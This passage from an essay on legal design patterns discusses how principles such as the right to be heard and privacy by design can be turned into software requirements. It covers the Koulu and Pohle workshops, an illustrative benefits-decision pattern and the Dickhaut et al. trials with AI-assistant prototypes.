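An authority that consults honestly and tests its service on every device will still make mistakes. Koulu draws on *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book on high-risk technologies. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part quickly affects the next. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable when a system is both tightly coupled and complex, so simple design choices cannot remove the risk.

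A benefits website is far less dangerous than the systems Perrow had in mind, but the Finnish service had a similar chain of failures. An interrupted registration led to the loss of a benefit before the claimant knew anything had gone wrong. Designers can allow time to catch such errors, for instance by having the office send a warning and wait two weeks before stopping a payment. Perrow's argument is weaker for benefits than for a nuclear reactor, because an employment office can easily tolerate a short delay.

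Koulu rightly concludes that people must always have access to legal redress, but seeking it has its own obstacles. Claimants have to notice the mistake, find out where to complain, and manage without any money they are owed while they wait. The Office of the Chancellor of Justice (Oikeuskanslerinvirasto) acknowledges that when an employment office wrongly states that someone isn't entitled to unemployment benefit, correcting the error on appeal takes time.

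The Chancellor's office also wants authorities to keep enough paper forms and personal service available for everyone to manage their affairs. One person wrote to say they no longer dared to use public transport because they didn't know how to buy a ticket.

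## How can legal principles be turned into software requirements?

Koulu wants designers to think about access from the start, but a programmer can't directly build "access" or "fairness". The team first has to decide what the word means for its system, and then describe that meaning precisely enough that someone can build and test it.

Koulu draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain the difficulties of building values into software. Designers concentrate on specifications and often don't ask what a value means. Groups and cultures interpret the same value differently, and when two values conflict, somebody has to justify the trade-off. The team must also study the finished system to learn whether it serves the value as intended. According to Nissenbaum, software engineering has few methods for these tasks.

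The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) quotes Nissenbaum's example of a hospital's patient records. To protect privacy, designers might let only certain staff open certain fields. But if privacy means control over information about oneself, the system should by default give access only to the patient. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, compares "privacy by design" without a definition of privacy to "democracy by design" that doesn't specify whether the democracy is direct or representative. Lawmakers, developers and the public may then each expect something different.

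Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, proposes translating a value into norms, and each norm into requirements. In the design of a hen house, animal welfare is the value and enough living space is one norm. The requirements might be at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. These figures are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't prove that the hens are well. Asked at a lecture whether a designer who cares about animals should design a battery cage at all, van de Poel replied that the method doesn't cover that question. A team could likewise write excellent requirements for a fraud check without asking whether the employment office should run one.

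### Why privacy law resists hardcoding

The legal scholar Dag Wiese Schartum, whom Koulu cites, finds "privacy by design" too vague to support a common design method. He divides design into four elements: architecture, data, process and interface. For the benefits form, a team might discuss whether to separate the fraud-check model from the payment system (architecture), which answers to store (data), what must happen before a payment stops (process) and what the claimant sees on the screen (interface). The division helps lawyers and programmers talk about the same part of the system, though they still must work out what the law requires of that part.

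When the GDPR was still a draft, Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes examined the most literal version of privacy by design, in which engineers write data protection rules into software that enforces them. This can work for some rules. An office can use a policy engine, a program that checks each request against a list of rules, to stop an unauthorised caseworker from opening a file, and it can change the list without rewriting the system. But the rule that an office may collect only the data it needs requires somebody to judge what it needs.

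Koops and Leenes identified five complications and concluded that nobody should read the duty as a demand for automatic enforcement. They thought it more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems. That avoids Hildebrandt's objection to "legal by design", but it gives programmers little practical guidance. Koops later returned to the problem. NIAS's *Privacy by Design*, a project description from the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, asks whether legal concepts such as proportionality can connect with technical ones such as default settings and access rights "in a way that works".

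Koulu (2024) argues in *In Search of Living Law* that putting a lawyer on the team only moves the translation problem into a conversation between people. The lawyer knows that fundamental rights can collide and are hard to interpret, but depends on the designers to explain how the system works. Suppose the benefits form deletes unfinished answers after 20 minutes. The programmer doesn't mention the timer because it looks like an ordinary security setting, and the lawyer doesn't ask about it because they don't know such timers exist.

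Koulu thinks legal and technical experts need "interactional expertise", a term from the sociology of science for knowing enough about a field to talk with its experts without being able to do their job. Legal design patterns are meant to help them talk to each other.

### From town squares to law

The idea of a design pattern comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who in the 1970s collected solutions to problems that recur in buildings and towns. He described a pattern as a rule that connects a context, a problem and a solution. The problem arises from "forces", the needs and facts that pull a design in different directions.

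One of Alexander's patterns, Small Public Squares, recommends a width of no more than 15 to 25 metres, which is smaller than architects often imagine. Alexander observed that large squares tend to look deserted, because a place needs a certain density of pedestrians to feel lively. People can also recognise a face or hear a voice only within about 25 to 30 metres. Each town can build its square differently as long as it keeps the connection between the size of the place and what people do there.

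Software engineers adopted the idea in the late 1980s, and a 1994 book by Erich Gamma and three colleagues made it popular. One of their patterns, Observer, applies when several parts of a program must respond to a change in another part. The part that changes keeps a list of the others and notifies them. A developer who hears "Observer" knows roughly what to build but can still write the code in many ways.

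Koulu and Pohle began discussing a legal version of design patterns in spring 2019. In *Finding design patterns in law*, Koulu, Peters and Pohle (2021) treated law as an abstract architecture that regulates how people interact. They identified three patterns in existing law and judged the approach most useful for procedural structures. This fits Koulu's background in procedural law, which already specifies who may do what and in which order.

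In *Legal Design Patterns*, Koulu and Pohle (2024) describe a pattern as having a name, a context, conflicting forces, a problem and a solution. Writing one requires knowing both the legal rules and how officials and others apply them in practice, because a pattern that only repeated the rules would be ordinary legal scholarship under a new name, and one that only described behaviour would lose its legal character. Koulu and Pohle also see a use for "AntiPatterns", descriptions of failed solutions that help others avoid repeating them. The laptop-only test of the Finnish jobseekers' service would be a good candidate.

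### What happened at the workshops

Koulu and Pohle found it hard to identify their first patterns and to say where each one applied, so they turned to the writers' workshop, a method that software engineers use. Participants discuss a draft at length while its author listens without joining in. A "shepherd" helps the author through one or more rounds of revision.

The first workshop took place in Berlin in June 2022, with invited researchers from law, technology and sociology. The organisers handed out proposed patterns at the start, and the group chose which to discuss next. Participants liked that the free discussion took them out of the usual legal framing, but it was also mentally tiring.

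For the second workshop, in Helsinki in June 2023, the organisers made two changes. They asked participants to submit rough sketches of their papers and read one another's in advance. This made it easier to find a common language but left less room for brainstorming. They also invited legal practitioners, all of whom worked on checking whether public authorities and courts act legally. The practitioners confirmed some of the scholars' ideas and challenged others, and Koulu and Pohle concluded that they should have invited more practitioners. They planned a third workshop for 2024 with at least as many practitioners as scholars.

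These changes brought the discussion closer to legal practice, but the people who joined were lawyers. Koulu and Pohle say they want to follow researchers in human-computer interaction, who include end users when they write patterns. By their account, neither the Berlin nor the Helsinki workshop included benefit claimants or working software developers.

### An example: the right to be heard

In a 2024 article, Koulu discusses the right to be heard, which gives the parties to a case the chance to present their side. Courts and authorities put it into practice through written statements, hearings and online portals. Physical arrangements matter too, and Koulu cites Linda Mulcahy's history of English courthouses, in which lawyers gained space near the judge while the public moved further away and became more passive. Koulu sees a risk that digital courts will repeat this, since a 2016 Council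 of Europe study found more digital tools for judges and lawyers than for citizens.

Koulu assesses whether people are really heard by asking how easily they can say something and whether they can tell that anyone has reacted. In a courtroom, the judge may nod or ask a follow-up question. An online system can confirm that a statement has arrived, but an automatic message also reminds people they are dealing with a machine. Koulu doesn't assume that everyone prefers to meet face to face.

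Koulu leaves the full pattern to future researchers. The version below is only an illustration for an online benefits decision, and it doesn't restate Finnish or EU law.

| Part | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Name | Reply before refusal |
| Context | An employment office handles benefit claims online. It is about to refuse, reduce or stop a payment, but the claimant may know something that is missing from the file. |
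| Forces | The office wants quick decisions and answers it can sort, but a claimant's explanation may not fit any menu option. Claimants need time to find documents, and may have no money while they wait. Strong identification protects their data but excludes people without banking codes. Telling claimants what the office suspects helps them reply, but may help a few of them hide fraud. |
| Problem | How can claimants answer the case against them early enough to affect the decision, and know that somebody has considered their answer? |
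| Solution | Before it decides, the office tells the claimant which facts it intends to rely on and what may happen. The claimant has 14 days to reply in their own words, online, on paper or by phone. A caseworker reads any reply, and the decision responds to its main points. |

A developer can build much of this into the system. It could lock a refusal until the 14 days have passed or the claimant has replied, and keep it locked while a reply is unread. It could offer a text box instead of a menu, save half-written replies, and show the claimant both when the reply arrived and when a caseworker opened it. If the office can't deliver its notice, the system could alert a caseworker and delay the start of the 14 days.

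The team can then test each of these requirements with invented cases. One tester tries to issue a refusal on day five, when the claimant hasn't replied, and the system should block it. Another tester starts a reply on a phone, closes the browser and checks the next day whether the text is still there.

Other parts need a person's judgement. Suppose the office sends its notice on 1 March, giving the claimant until 15 March to reply, but the claimant is in hospital and replies on 18 March. The software can accept the reply, mark it as three days late and pass it to a caseworker, who decides whether the hospital stay excuses the delay.

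Lawyers would also have to say whether 14 days is long enough, whether the office must keep paying in the meantime, and when it may withhold facts to protect a fraud investigation. The software also can't verify that a caseworker took the reply seriously. It can require some text in the response field, but a busy caseworker may paste the same sentence into every decision. The office could have a lawyer compare a random sample of decisions with the replies. Koulu stresses the experience of being heard as well as the formal right, so the office could also ask claimants whether they felt heard. However, someone can feel heard and still receive a wrong decision.

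### Would patterns help developers?

Koulu and Pohle warn that almost anything can look like a pattern. Their collection discusses the rule of law as perhaps the highest-order pattern in Western legal systems, but a developer could do very little with "the rule of law" as an instruction. Tuomas Pöysti, who has served as Chancellor of Justice, contributes a less abstract pattern on precaution when scientific knowledge is uncertain. Patterns that are too narrow merely rename existing legal concepts. Koulu and Pohle rely on group discussion to find the right level of abstraction. They find the concept's open-endedness liberating, though a programmer with a deadline is more likely to find it a nuisance.

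The Small Public Squares pattern is useful partly because Alexander linked its dimensions to facts about sight and hearing. The 14 days in the benefits example have no such support, so the office would have to find out how long claimants need to obtain a medical certificate or a letter from a landlord. Koulu and Pohle leave open how much empirical research a legal pattern needs and which legal sources its writers should use. Alexander also expected the community to discuss a pattern before adopting it. A workshop of scholars and legal overseers is a poor substitute for that discussion, especially if the pattern is meant to reduce the legitimacy gap.

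Neither of the two 2024 articles reports a trial in which developers built anything from a legal design pattern, though a German-language team had already run one with narrower patterns. In *Lawfulness by design*, Dickhaut, Janson and colleagues (2023) worked with developers and legal experts to write eleven patterns for AI-based assistants, on subjects such as deletion routines, wake words and emotional data. Each pattern lists a goal for the developer, the relevant legal requirements, a solution and its likely consequences. One suggested solution, for emotional data, is to recognise emotions on the user's own device.

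In the first test, 45 graduate students of business and information systems designed a chatbot prototype to help with a university course. Everyone received the relevant legal texts and interviews with the lecturers, and 24 randomly chosen students also received the patterns. Nine experts in law or systems development then assessed the prototypes without knowing who had used the patterns. They rated the prototypes designed with patterns significantly higher for meeting legal requirements. However, the students spent a lot of time matching patterns to requirements, so the researchers added the corresponding data protection rules to each pattern.

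This is good evidence that the patterns helped these students. But it doesn't show whether the format mattered, because the patterns also contained ready-made solutions, and a plain checklist with the same advice might have worked as well. Experienced developers might also benefit less, or have less patience for a catalogue.

For the second test, the researchers used the patterns to build a voice assistant for exam preparation, and students tried it for up to half an hour a day for a week. Some of the students then acted as plaintiffs against the university in four simulated court cases, with two real judges and four real lawyers. In one, the plaintiff complained that the assistant kept results for too long, and the defence pointed to the deletion pattern. The university won all four cases. But the researchers didn't simulate any cases about an assistant built without the patterns, so it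 isn't known whether the university would have lost those.

In the trials, lawyers also used the patterns as evidence of why the developers had made particular choices, which is relevant to Koulu's wish for transparency of design. But the judges then needed proof that the developers had followed the patterns, so Dickhaut and colleagues added a field for the developer's signature. The signature identifies someone who can answer for the choice, although a court may still need to inspect the software.

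The results favour patterns with a fairly definite technical solution, such as deleting data at the end of term. The right to be heard depends much more on what the organisation does around the software. Wong (2025) argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that tools for building values into products usually overlook the organisational politics that limit what technology workers can do. A developer may fully understand and implement "Reply before refusal", but if the employment office gives caseworkers two minutes per claim, they will have little time to read what claimants write.
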